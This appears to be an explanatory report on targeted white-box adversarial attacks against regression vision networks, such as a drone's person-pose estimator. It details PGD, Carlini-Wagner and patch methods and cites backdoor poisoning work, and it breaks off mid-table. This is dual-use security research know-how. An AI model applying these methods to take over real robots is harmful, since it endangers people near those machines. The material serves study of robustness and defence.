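# Targeted white-box attacks on vision networks that predict continuous values

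## What does it mean to choose a network's numerical output?

A targeted white-box attack on a regression network alters an image so that the network returns numbers the attacker chose in advance. A regression network is a neural network that outputs one or more continuous values, such as a position or an angle, rather than picking one label from a fixed list as a classifier does. Vision networks that do regression estimate where a person stands, how a camera has moved or how far a car should turn its wheel. Machines often act on these estimates without anyone checking them, so an attacker who can set an estimate may gain some influence over the machine.

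### A network with four outputs

Palossi, Zimmerman and colleagues built PULP-Frontnet, a small regression network, for a 27-gram quadrotor drone that follows a person while hovering in front of them (*Fully Onboard AI-powered Human-Drone Pose Estimation*, 2021). The network takes a grey-scale camera image of 160 by 96 pixels and outputs four numbers that give the person's pose relative to the drone: the distance ahead (x), the offset to the side (y), the height (z) and the yaw (rotation about the vertical axis). *Vision-State Fusion* (2022), which builds on the same network, defines yaw as the angle between the person's forward axis and the drone's.

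The network is a function from 15,360 pixel values to four numbers. In its largest version, about 300,000 adjustable weights, called parameters, determine that function.

To find good parameters, Palossi and colleagues recorded 6,657 frames of people walking about a room while motion-capture cameras measured the true poses. Training then compared the network's predictions with the measured poses and adjusted the parameters, over and over, to shrink the absolute differences between them (the L1 loss). Mean squared error is the more typical choice for regression, according to *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026). Either way the problem has the same shape. Write w for the parameters, f for the network, xᵢ for a training image, yᵢ for its measured pose and ℓ for the loss. Training looks for

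the w that minimises Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; w), yᵢ).

An attack keeps this machinery and changes what moves. The parameters are now frozen, and the image is the thing to adjust. The attacker takes an image x, picks a target prediction y*, and looks for

the change δ that minimises ℓ(f(x + δ; w), y*), with δ no larger than ε.

Both searches use gradients, which give the direction in which a small change lowers the loss fastest. Training uses the gradient with respect to the parameters, and the attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for computing the parameter gradient, also computes the pixel gradient efficiently, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) pointed out for classifiers.

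An attacker can also choose the numerical output of a model that doesn't take images. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025), in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis*, give the example of a surveyor who values houses with a prediction model. A house 1 km from the nearest station gets a valuation of £500,000. An identical house 4 km away gets considerably less, so its owner is tempted to misreport the distance. In the paper's formula, the owner sets a target somewhat above the true value and alters the data to minimise the squared difference between the model's valuation and that target. Without a limit on the changes, the owner would claim to live next to the station, and the surveyor would notice. Benfield and colleagues therefore require the altered data to stay similar to the original, which limits the changes as ε does.

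### Targeted and untargeted attacks

Suppose a person stands 1.5 metres in front of the drone, in the centre of the image. An attacker who wants the drone to drift left might choose a y* in which the person is still 1.5 metres ahead but one metre to the left, at the same height and facing the same way. A targeted attack minimises the distance between the prediction and this y*. The attack succeeds to the extent that all four predicted numbers are close to y*.

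An untargeted attack only makes the prediction wrong, by pushing the output away from the correct value in whatever direction is easiest. The network might place a person a metre too far away, too near, or off to the right. The attacker doesn't choose which, even though the error can be larger than any a targeted attack achieves on the same image.

The distinction between targeted and untargeted attacks comes from work on classifiers. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls an attack targeted if the attacker selects the class and untargeted if any incorrect class will do. In regression, the attacker selects a target value y* on a continuous scale, and the attack succeeds if the network's output is close to y*.

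### How much of the image may change

The perturbation budget ε limits how far the altered image may differ from the original. Two measures of this difference are common. The maximum norm (written L∞) is the largest change to any single pixel. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which is Euclidean distance with one dimension per pixel.

The maximum norm and the L2 norm limit an attack in different ways. If every pixel in PULP-Frontnet's input, scaled from 0 to 1, shifts by one grey level out of 255, the change has a maximum norm of 1/255, or about 0.004, and an L2 norm of about 0.49. Shifting a single pixel by 124 grey levels gives about the same L2 norm but a maximum norm 124 times as large. A maximum-norm budget therefore lets the attacker change every pixel slightly but none strongly, while an L2 budget allows stronger changes to some pixels if others change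 less.

Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of the pixels, to explain how changing each pixel by one grey level can matter. If the attacker shifts each of n pixels by ε in the direction that raises the output, the output rises by ε·m·n, where m is the average magnitude of the weights. This effect grows with n, while the maximum norm of the change stays at ε. For 15,360 pixels and a shift of 1/255, the output rises by about 60m. Turning a single pixel with a weight of average magnitude from black to white would change the output by only m.

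Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though not linear, are close enough to linear for the same thing to happen. They changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave a photograph by adding a perturbation about the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image. The experiment stands, but Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018) note in *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* that other researchers have disputed the explanation.

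A change under such a budget can take several forms:

- A whole-image perturbation may touch every pixel, usually faintly, and the attacker computes it for one particular image. On a moving robot the next frame is a different image, so the attacker has to compute another.
- A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker can add to most images. The attacker optimises it over a sample of images instead of one.
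- An adversarial patch covers a limited region, and within that region the pixels may change as much as the attacker likes. Hanfeld, Wahba and colleagues, in *Kidnapping Deep Learning-based Multirotors using Optimized Flying Adversarial Patches*, describe patches as small images that an attacker can place in the environment to manipulate a network's prediction.

A patch is visible to anyone looking at the scene, so it is limited mainly by its area. Its advantage is that the attacker can print it instead of breaking into the robot's software. The printed patch has to work at different distances, angles and lighting conditions, so expectation over transformation optimises the average loss over many random placements and views.

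### What the attacker must know and touch

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the network's parameters. NIST's definition also includes knowledge of the training data, but computing the gradient requires only the architecture and the parameters. NIST calls white-box knowledge a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. A defence that works only while the parameters stay secret is weak, partly because they can leak and partly because an attack can succeed without them. Attackers can estimate gradients by querying the network many times, or train a substitute network, attack that, and try the result on the real one.

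Besides knowing the network, the attacker must get the altered pixels to it. A whole-image or universal perturbation usually requires write access to the image somewhere between the camera and the network, and an intruder with that much access to a drone may have simpler ways to attack it. A patch only has to be in the camera's view. Neither approach changes the network's parameters or training data.

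Palossi and colleagues converted PULP-Frontnet to 8-bit arithmetic so that it would run on a small drone's processor. An attacker who computes gradients on the full-precision version is attacking a slightly different function from the one the drone runs.

A backdoor attack can produce the same visible result, but the attacker interferes with training so that the finished network responds to a planted trigger. Coster (2025), in *Backdoor attacks on deep regression models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft, did this to a network that estimates the yaw, roll and pitch of a head. He put a single green pixel in the corner of some training images and changed their labels to 90, 0 and 0 degrees. With 2% of the images poisoned, the network was off by about 1.7 degrees on clean test images, the same as an unpoisoned network. When the green pixel was present, its output differed from the planted values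 by about 0.6 degrees on average. With 0.1% poisoned, that difference rose to about 5 degrees.

That is precise control, and it is much easier to get, because the attacker has in effect trained the network to give the chosen output. The green pixel has no special effect on an honestly trained network. The attacks in this report start from such a network and search for a pattern to which it already responds. Both cases can be called "white-box", since Coster uses the term for his own setting, in which the attacker has the full training set. They differ in the stage at which the attacker intervenes. NIST classes attacks on a finished model's inputs as evasion and backdoors as poisoning, and notes that backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that need control of both the training data and the test data.

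### From classifiers to drones

Researchers were fooling spam filters by 2004, but the modern work began in 2013, when two groups independently used gradients to construct misleading inputs. One group, Szegedy and colleagues, studied deep image classifiers in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) and coined the term "adversarial examples". Their attack was already targeted, searching for the smallest change, measured by the L2 norm, that would move the prediction to a chosen class. They also found that the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced a much faster method that takes a single gradient step. Later researchers repeated this step many times, which gave projected gradient descent (PGD).

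Regression got attention later than classification, and less of it. Balda and colleagues attacked networks that colour grey images and networks that compress and rebuild them, both of which output continuous pixel values. Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, called the regression setting "understudied" and tested a defence on tables of data about house prices, crime, malware and ship engines, among other things. They specify a white-box attacker who knows the weights and the training data, and may move each normalised input by up to 0.1. This attacker maximises the squared error, and Balda and colleagues likewise maximised the change in the output. These untargeted attacks showed that slightly altered inputs can make regression networks badly wrong, but they did not test whether an attacker could choose the wrong output.

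The imbalance has lasted, at least for tabular data. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025) counts 61 attacks in the literature, 58 of which target classification. That count excludes vision, where robots have given people a practical reason to care about regression.

*Adversarial Attacks On Aerial Vehicle Policies*, an October 2022 poster by Hanfeld, Hönig and colleagues, outlines a targeted attack on a drone that uses a network like PULP-Frontnet to follow a person. The attacker knows the network's parameters and would take control of the drone with a second drone carrying a printed patch. A placement algorithm inserts the patch into camera images as it would appear from a given relative position of the two drones. Hanfeld and colleagues then compute the l2 loss between the network's predictions and a "predefined adversarial target label", which corresponds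 to y*. A gradient step on this loss updates both the pixels of the patch and the relative pose of the drone that carries it.

The poster's stated goal is "full control over the victim UAV" (the drone under attack). The abstract describes an attack that the group was "planning to perform", and the poster lists future work that includes real-world experiments, tests on low-precision networks, and the use of several patches to cover the x, y and z directions. The group's drone experiments began to appear the next year in *Flying Adversarial Patches* (Hanfeld, Höhne and colleagues, 2023), and other researchers have since tried targeted attacks on policies that control robot arms.

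## How is the altered image computed?

The attacker looks for a change δ to the image x that brings the prediction as close as possible to the target y* within the perturbation budget:

minimise ‖f(x + δ) − y*‖ subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Every pixel of x + δ must also stay between 0 (black) and 1 (white), or the result is no longer an image.

Instead of fixing a budget, the attacker can make the size of the change part of what the search minimises:

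minimise ‖δ‖ + c · ℓ(f(x + δ), y*).

In this penalty form, ℓ is a loss that grows with the output error, and the positive number c sets how heavily that error is weighted relative to the size of the change. An attacker with a budget decides how much the image may change and then sees how close the prediction gets, while an attacker with a penalty looks for the smallest change that gets the prediction close enough. Szegedy and colleagues used a penalty in their attack on classifiers because, as Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the version with a strict condition on the label can be very difficult to solve.

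Most of the methods below come from work on classifiers. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* points out that, in theory, an attacker can adapt a classification attack to regression by changing the objective, but it finds that researchers have done little to extend the theory or the measures of success to regression.

### The gradient of the output error

Suppose the network has m outputs and the image has n pixels. The Jacobian J is a matrix with m rows and n columns, and its entry Jᵢⱼ is the rate at which output i changes as pixel j gets brighter. For PULP-Frontnet, the drone network with four outputs, J has 4 rows and 15,360 columns.

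Write r = f(x + δ) − y* for the current error, which has one component per output, and take half its squared length as the loss:

L = ½(r₁² + r₂² + … + rₘ²).

When pixel j changes slightly, each rᵢ changes at the rate Jᵢⱼ. By the chain rule, L then changes at the rate r₁J₁ⱼ + r₂J₂ⱼ + … + rₘJₘⱼ. Collecting these rates for all the pixels gives the gradient:

∇L = Jᵀr = Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − y*).

The factor of one half is there only to cancel the 2 that comes from differentiating a square.

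Each row of J is a pattern of pixel changes that raises one output, and the gradient is the sum of these patterns, weighted by the current errors. If the attacker wants the drone's network to place a person one metre to the left, with the distance, height and yaw unchanged, only the sideways error is nonzero at the start, so the first gradient is a multiple of a single row of J. After one step the other three outputs have probably drifted, because many of the same pixels affect them. Their errors then enter the gradient, so the next step partly corrects the drift, which an untargeted attack does not need to do.

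The attacker doesn't need to compute J itself, because backpropagation computes Jᵀr in one backward pass. This matters for networks that output whole images, because their J can be very large. Balda and colleagues estimate that the Jacobian of a network that reconstructs a 680 × 480-pixel colour image would hold around 8 × 10¹¹ numbers.

### Squared L2, plain L2 and L1

Half the squared distance is one of several possible losses, and the choice of loss affects the search differently far from the target than near it.

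| Loss | Gradient | Far from the target | Near the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared L2, ½‖r‖² | Jᵀr | Large, and dominated by the outputs with the biggest errors | Fades to zero along with the error |
| Plain L2, ‖r‖ | Jᵀr / ‖r‖ | Same direction as squared L2, but no larger for a larger error | Doesn't fade, and has no defined value exactly at the target |
| L1, the sum of the \|rᵢ\| | Jᵀ sign(r) | Every output that is still wrong counts equally | Doesn't fade, and an output's contribution flips when it crosses its target |

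If the predicted person is 1 metre off sideways and 0.1 metres off in distance, squared L2 gives the sideways error ten times the weight in the gradient. L1 gives both errors the same weight, so it corrects small errors sooner. The gradient of squared L2 shrinks as the prediction approaches the target, which helps the search settle there. With plain L2 or L1, an optimiser that takes fixed steps tends to overshoot the target repeatedly unless the steps are made smaller.

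For a single image, the gradients of the squared and plain L2 losses point in the same direction. The directions can differ when the attacker averages the loss over many images to make a universal perturbation or a patch. If the Jacobians are similar, an image whose prediction is 2 metres from the target contributes twenty times as much to the squared-L2 gradient as one whose prediction is 10 centimetres away. Under plain L2 the two contribute equally, so the search is more likely to leave a few predictions far from the target while it brings the rest very close.

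### Outputs in different units

Three of PULP-Frontnet's outputs are lengths and the fourth, yaw, is an angle, so the plain distance between two predictions depends on the units. With yaw in radians, an error of 0.1 counts as much as an error of 0.1 metres. In degrees, the same yaw error is 5.7, and its square is more than 3,000 times that of the 0.1-metre error, so the search would almost exclusively reduce the yaw error.

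The remedy is to give each output a weight wᵢ:

L = ½(w₁r₁² + w₂r₂² + … + wₘrₘ²), with gradient JᵀWr,

where W is the diagonal matrix of the weights. A sensible weight is 1/sᵢ², where sᵢ is the error the attacker would tolerate in output i. With tolerances of 0.1 metres and 0.2 radians, an error of exactly that size counts the same in either output. A weight of zero leaves an output free to go wherever it likes. Angles have a further complication, because 359 degrees and 1 degree are only 2 degrees apart, and full three-dimensional rotations need a distance measure of their own.

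### Projected gradient descent, line by line

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard way to solve the problem with a budget. For a maximum-norm budget it runs as follows:

1. Start near the clean image, by adding to each pixel of x a random amount between −ε and ε.
2. Run the network on the current image and subtract y* from the prediction, which gives r.
3. Backpropagate r to get the gradient g = Jᵀr.
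4. Subtract α · sign(g) from the image. Each pixel with a positive gradient gets darker by the step size α, and each pixel with a negative gradient gets brighter by α.
5. Project the result back into the allowed set. Any pixel that has moved more than ε from its value in x goes back to the limit, and any pixel below 0 or above 1 goes back into range.
6. Return to line 2, for a fixed number of steps or until the error is small enough, and keep the image with the smallest error.

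In one formula, lines 2 to 5 are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ − α · sign(Jᵀ(f(xₜ) − y*))),

where Π is the projection and J is the Jacobian at the current image xₜ. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, have a plus sign in place of the minus, because they were raising a classifier's loss on the correct label. A targeted attack lowers the distance to y*, so it steps the other way.

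Line 4 keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient and discards its size because the budget is a maximum norm. Under that norm, moving one pixel by α doesn't limit how far the others can move, so every pixel moves by the full α. Balda and colleagues derive the best small step for a family of norms, and the sign step is the case for the maximum norm. Under an L2 budget, the best step is the gradient scaled to length α, and the projection then shrinks δ to length ε whenever it is longer.

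The single-step method of Goodfellow and colleagues is one iteration with α = ε and no random start. With smaller steps, the attacker recomputes the gradient as the image changes, which takes one forward and one backward pass per step. To optimise a patch, the attacker runs the same kind of loop on only the patch's pixels, with a loss averaged over many views, and can also use gradients to adjust the patch's placement.

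*Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) still describes PGD as widely employed. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks models that read marks on ballots. It mainly uses APGD, a variant of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and calls it state of the art.

### An image with three pixels

A linear network small enough to work through by hand shows what the attack can and can't do. It has three pixels and two outputs, and its Jacobian is the same everywhere:

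J = [[2, 0, 1], [0, 1, 1]].

Brightening pixel 1 by 0.1 raises output 1 by 0.2. Pixel 2 affects only output 2. Pixel 3 raises both outputs together.

Suppose the attacker wants to raise output 1 by 0.5 and lower output 2 by 0.5, a desired change of d = (0.5, −0.5). At the start r = −d, and the gradient is Jᵀr = (−1, 0.5, 0). A sign step of size 0.1 therefore brightens pixel 1, darkens pixel 2 and leaves pixel 3 alone. The outputs change by (0.2, −0.1), and the distance to the target falls from 0.71 to 0.5. Further steps go like this:

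| Step | Gradient | Change to the pixels | Output change still needed | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (−1, 0.5, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.50 |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.1, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.2) | 0.28 |
| 3 | (−0.4, 0.2, 0) | (0.1, −0.1, 0) | (0, −0.1) | 0.10 |
| 4 | (0, 0.1, 0.1) | (0, −0.1, −0.1) | (0.1, 0.1) | 0.14 |

The fourth step overshoots because a sign step has the same length no matter how small the remaining error is. Line 6 therefore keeps the best image instead of the last one, and attackers often shrink α as they go. With a budget of ε = 0.2 in the maximum norm, progress would have stopped after two steps, because pixels 1 and 2 reach their limits and the projection undoes the third step. The distance would stay at 0.28, the smallest that any perturbation within that budget can achieve.

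For a linear network there is also an exact answer to how small a perturbation can be. The smallest one, in the L2 norm, that changes the outputs by exactly d is

δ = Jᵀ(JJᵀ)⁻¹d.

Here JJᵀ = [[5, 1], [1, 2]]. For d = (0.5, −0.5), the formula gives δ = (1/3, −1/3, −1/6), which has norm 0.5. If the attacker instead wants both outputs to rise by 0.5, then d = (0.5, 0.5). This d has the same norm as the first, but the smallest perturbation that achieves it is δ = (1/9, 2/9, 5/18), which has a smaller norm of about 0.37.

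The difference comes from pixel 3. When both outputs should rise, brightening it moves both toward their targets. When one should rise and the other fall, any change to pixel 3 that moves one output toward its target moves the other away, so most of the change must come from pixels 1 and 2. Some targets therefore need a larger perturbation than others even when they are equally far from the clean prediction, depending on how much the outputs rely on the same pixels. In the extreme case, two rows of J are multiples of each other. The two outputs then always move in a fixed ratio, and increasing the budget cannot make them reach a target that requires a different ratio.

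An attacker who constrains fewer outputs can use a slightly smaller perturbation. Raising output 1 by 0.5 while holding output 2 fixed requires a perturbation of norm 0.236. If output 2 has weight zero, a norm of 0.224 is enough, but output 2 also rises by 0.1.

### Balda, Behboodi and Mathar's linearised framework

A real network isn't linear, but over a small enough change to the image it is nearly so:

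f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ.

Balda and colleagues built a general framework on this approximation, extending their earlier *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming* (2018). Their attack is untargeted and maximises the squared distance between the prediction and the true output y. The attacker usually doesn't know y in tasks such as colouring grey photographs, so Balda and colleagues assume that the network's prediction for the unaltered image is close to y. The problem then reduces to maximising ‖Jδ‖ within the budget.

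How hard this is depends on the norm:

- With an L2 budget there is an exact solution, the direction in pixel space that J stretches most (the leading eigenvector of JᵀJ).
- With a budget on the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack spends everything on one pixel, the one whose column of J is longest.
- With a maximum-norm budget, finding the exact optimum is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. Balda and colleagues use a greedy approximation, which goes through the pixels from most to least influential and gives each the sign that adds to the output change so far.

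On the three-pixel network with an L2 budget of 0.5, the untargeted L2 solution moves the outputs by about (1.10, 0.33), a distance of 1.15. The same budget is only just enough for the targeted change of (0.5, −0.5), a distance of 0.71. The untargeted attack causes a larger error because it can choose the direction in which the outputs move furthest.

The targeted problem is easier in one respect, because standard convex solvers can find its optimum even under a maximum norm. To aim at y*, the attacker minimises ‖f(x) + Jδ − y*‖² within the budget, which is a least-squares problem with limits on δ. The NP-hard case arises only from maximising. The optimum for the linear approximation is the optimum for the network only as far as the approximation holds.

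Balda and colleagues also give a less demanding version that uses the gradient of the loss and never stores J. If the clean prediction stands in for the true output, the error at the clean image is zero, so the gradient, Jᵀ0, is also zero and the attack can't start. They therefore compute the gradient at a random point nearby. A targeted attacker doesn't have this problem, since y* already differs from the clean prediction.

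The version that needs less computation can also repeat the linearisation, taking T steps of size ε/T and recomputing the gradient at each step. Repeating it lowered the colouring network's output quality by an average of more than 10 decibels over 20 images, so the mean squared error rose more than tenfold. The networks that compress and rebuild images were more robust. One of them, trained on small colour photographs, resisted changes to a single pixel, but changes to 100 pixels (nearly a tenth of the image) degraded its output far more than random noise did.

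### Hitting a chosen value

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, solve the targeted problem, but for tabular data instead of images. A Bayesian model keeps a distribution of plausible parameter settings and can average its predictions over them. The attacker minimises ‖μ(x′) − G*‖², where μ is the average prediction for the altered input x′ and G* is the target. The gradient is an error multiplied by a Jacobian. Usually neither factor can be computed exactly, so Arce and colleagues estimate each from a separate random sample of parameter settings and then take projected gradient steps.

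The attack was tested on linear models that predict wine quality, the heating load of buildings and Californian house values. The target was always twice the average value in the training data. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the typical distance to the target fell from 2.27 to 0.025 for the houses, from 5.94 to 1.39 for the wine and from 5.96 to 3.52 for the heating load. The attacker therefore had almost complete control over the house-value model, but removed only about 40% of the distance for the heating-load model. Measuring success only by larger errors would have hidden this difference.

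Arce and colleagues also attacked a small Bayesian neural network. In their scenario, a winery misreports a wine's measurements to raise its estimated value from about 1.4 to a target of 3. Repeated gradient steps reached the target with a budget of 0.5. An attack that computed the gradient only once needed a larger budget and was less stable.

### Penalties, Adam and the tanh trick

The penalty form requires choosing c. On the three-pixel network, the squared version, which minimises ½‖δ‖² + (c/2)‖Jδ − d‖² with d = (0.5, −0.5), has an exact solution. For c = 1, the best perturbation has norm 0.32 and leaves the prediction 0.24 from the target. For c = 10, the norm is 0.47 and the gap is 0.035. No finite c closes the gap, because the gradient of the squared loss shrinks to zero as the prediction nears the target, while the penalty on δ still favours a smaller perturbation. A loss whose gradient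 doesn't shrink this way, such as the unsquared L2 distance, can close the gap at a finite c.

Carlini and Wagner studied how to choose c when attacking classifiers. In an experiment on handwritten digits, their attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. With c above 1, it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. They recommend the smallest c that works and find it by binary search, which tries a value, raises it after a failure and lowers it after a success.

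They also compared three ways of keeping the pixels between 0 and 1. Clipping the image after every step, as PGD does, can work poorly with optimisers that remember earlier steps, because the clipping changes the image behind the optimiser's back. Clipping inside the loss function avoids that, but a pixel that has gone well past the limit then has a gradient of zero, and the search can't tell that it should come back. Their third method replaces each pixel value with a function of a new variable w:

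pixel value = ½(tanh(w) + 1).

The value of tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel stays between 0 and 1 whatever value w takes. The optimiser can therefore search over w without limits. An attacker can enforce a maximum-norm budget in the same way, by setting δ = ε · tanh(w).

Carlini and Wagner mostly used Adam, an optimiser popular for training networks, to run the search. Adam keeps running averages of each pixel's gradient and squared gradient, and uses them to set that pixel's step size. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but was substantially slower. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) treats the optimiser, the change of variables and the random start as separate components of an attack.

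The optimiser works with continuous values, but a stored image has only 256 levels per pixel, so the finished image must be rounded. Rounding slightly weakens the attack, and this matters more when the perturbation is smaller. Carlini and Wagner therefore count an attack as successful only if it still works after rounding. If it doesn't, they adjust one pixel at a time to make it work again.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack for regression

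*White-Box Target Attack for EEG-Based BCI Regression Problems* (Meng, Lin and colleagues, 2019) adapts this method to models that use brain signals recorded by electrodes on the scalp. One model estimates how drowsy a driver is, and another predicts how quickly a person will react. An attacker who lowered the drowsiness estimate could keep a tired driver on the road.

For a model g, a true value y and a chosen shift t, their attack looks for the smallest change to the input such that

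g(x′) ≥ y + t.

However, Meng and colleagues replace the true value y with the clean prediction g(x) in both the loss and the count of successes. The attack thus shifts the model's prediction by t, regardless of y. This makes the test fairer, because a model that already overestimated someone's drowsiness by 0.2 would meet a target of y + 0.2 without any attack.

The loss is max{g(x) + t − g(x′), 0}. It falls steadily as the prediction for the altered image, g(x′), rises, and it stays at zero once g(x′) passes the threshold g(x) + t. The full objective adds the L2 size of the change, and nine rounds of binary search set c, the constant that balances the two terms. A tanh function keeps the input in range. Meng and colleagues also tested a version of the repeated sign step with the same loss.

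With t = 0.2, both attacks succeeded on about 99% of inputs or more. For a small neural network trained and tested on the same drivers, the results were:

| Method | Average prediction | Success rate | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.3715 | – | – |
| Carlini-Wagner for regression | 0.5717 | 99.94% | 0.59 |
| Repeated sign steps | 0.6168 | 99.54% | 1.73 |
| Random noise | 0.3715 | 0% | 1.87 |

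The random noise was larger than either attack's perturbation and achieved nothing, so the direction of the change matters far more than its size.

The condition g(x′) ≥ g(x) + t sets only a minimum, so a prediction ten times too high would count as a success. The Carlini-Wagner version raised the average prediction by 0.2002, and nearly every shift was at least 0.2, so almost all of them must have ended just past the threshold. This precision comes from the penalty on the size of the change to the image, because a larger shift would have increased the penalty without making the attack any more successful. The sign steps had no such penalty and overshot to an average shift of 0.245. An attacker who wanted the same precision with several outputs would need a condition on each of them, and the conditions could conflict, as they do in the three-pixel network.

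The average L2 change needed to shift the prediction by 0.2 also varied. It was 0.40 for a neural network that estimated the drowsiness of drivers it hadn't trained on, and 6.75 for a linear model of reaction times trained and tested on the same people.

### Where linearity fails and why restarts help

In a linear network, following the gradient always leads to the best solution within the budget. But many real networks contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold, so the gradient can be zero even when a solution exists. Suppose a network has a single output f = max(0, p − 0.3), where p is the brightness of one pixel. The clean image has p = 0.2, so the output is 0, and the attacker wants 0.1 with a budget of ε = 0.2. Raising p to 0.4 would achieve this, but at p = 0.2 small changes don't affect the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD from the clean image never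 moves.

A random start between 0 and 0.4 has a one in four chance of landing above 0.3, where the gradient points straight to the solution. With ten random starts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. Real networks have many such units, and their loss surfaces have valleys where a search can get stuck far from the best solution.

Evidence from classifiers supports the use of restarts. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that most attacks benefit from them, especially against networks trained to resist attack. *Make Some Noise* (2022) explains that in networks trained against single-step attacks, a misleading peak in the loss very close to the clean image can send a single step the wrong way, and that taking a random step first helps to escape it. In *Adversarial Training for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Li, Shi and colleagues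 (2023) give a similar reason for random starts in regression. They use PGD to find where a network that solves differential equations is most wrong. They call this attack "targeted", but it maximises the error.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many perturbations that were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggests that a handful of restarts would do nearly as well as thousands. The target was a classifier, though, and many different wrong answers can raise a classifier's loss. An attacker who needs a network to output four particular numbers has fewer solutions to find, and the experiment doesn't show whether separate runs would then reach such similar losses.

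A targeted attacker can recognize a perfect result because the distance to y* can't fall below zero. If a run stops above zero, the target may be unreachable within the budget, or the search may have got stuck. If many restarts stop at about the same distance, the budget is probably the cause, though this doesn't prove it.

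## How does this differ from attacking a classifier?

A classifier divides the space of all possible images into regions, one for each label, and an attacker only has to move an image across a boundary between two of them. Moving the image further just makes the classifier more confident of the wrong label. As Meng and colleagues explain, the Carlini-Wagner attack on classifiers has a setting that requires the target class to score higher than the next-highest class by a chosen amount. With this margin, the attack can still succeed if something later weakens the perturbation.

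A regression network has no decision boundaries. As the image changes, the prediction moves continuously from correct to slightly wrong to badly wrong. Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, point out that regression therefore has no general equivalent of misclassification. Researchers usually call an output adversarial once a task-specific measure of error passes a threshold.

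A classifier with 1,000 labels has 999 wrong ones, and the attacker can try them all or pick the one the classifier rates least likely. A regression network has infinitely many possible outputs, so the attacker has no such list to choose from. According to *Adversarial Interaction Attack* (Koren, Ke and colleagues, 2021), this makes targeted attacks on regression more difficult and explains why most attacks had been untargeted.

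An attacker also can't expect to hit the target exactly. The images that a classifier gives a particular label fill a region with some volume. But PULP-Frontnet outputs four numbers, so the images that produce a particular output must satisfy four equations at once. They typically form a 15,356-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the 15,360-dimensional space of images. Once the pixels are rounded to 256 levels, there may be no image exactly on that surface. To count successes, an attacker therefore has to decide how close to y* the output must be.

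### How near is near enough?

Koren and colleagues set their tolerance by asking people. Their networks take one person's movements, given as the positions of 15 joints in each frame, and predict how a second person will react. The input is a moving skeleton instead of an image, but the output is also continuous. In one example, the attack slightly changes the movements of someone offering a handshake, and the network predicts a punch in reply.

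The researchers attacked the networks with five target reactions at six perturbation budgets and showed the results to 82 people, including computer science staff and students. Each person picked the smallest budget at which the predicted figure seemed to perform the target reaction. The researchers used the most popular choice to set the tolerance κ, the maximum total distance between the predicted and target joints over all frames.

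| Target reaction | Tolerance κ | Judges who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Kicking | 93.17 | 71 |
| Handshaking | 79.52 | 44 |
| Departing | 71.77 | 26 |
| Punching | 52.04 | 58 |
| Pushing | 22.77 | 49 |

The attack counts as a success if the prediction is close enough to its target, and the allowed distance is four times as large for a predicted kick as for a predicted push. With these tolerances, the attack reached nearly every target on both networks tested. It changed only the depth of each joint, by at most 0.3 on one network and 0.45 on the other. Depth ranges from 0 to about 7.8.

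These success rates depend heavily on the threshold for counting an attack as a success. In the handshake example, 44 judges saw a handshake at a budget of 0.225, but 14 others didn't see one until the budget had doubled to 0.45 and the distance had fallen to 35. The loss is also zero at the edge of the tolerance rather than at its centre, because in each frame it measures the distance from the prediction to the surface of a sphere around the target pose.

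For a robot, the task can determine how close the prediction must be to the attacker's target. If a drone would fly to practically the same spot whether the predicted person is 1 metre or 95 centimetres to the left, then 95 centimetres is close enough for an attacker aiming for 1 metre.

### The cross-entropy gradient and the distance gradient

A classifier computes a score zₖ for each class k, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

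pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

A targeted attack on class t usually minimises the cross-entropy, −log pₜ, which equals −zₜ + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The derivative with respect to a score zₖ is pₖ, except for the target class, where it is pₜ − 1. With J_z for the Jacobian of the scores and eₜ for the list that has a 1 in position t and 0 everywhere else, the gradient with respect to the image is

∇L = J_zᵀ(p − eₜ).

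The squared distance to y* has the gradient Jᵀ(f(x + δ) − y*). Both gradients multiply a transposed Jacobian by the difference between the current output and the desired one, but this term behaves differently in each as the attack proceeds. The table compares a two-class classifier with a one-output regression network.

| Target score minus other score | Classifier's error term, pₜ − 1 | Prediction minus y*, which is regression's error term |
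|---|---|---|
| −4 | −0.98 | −2 |
| 0 (the boundary) | −0.50 | −1 |
| 4 | −0.02 | 0 (the target) |
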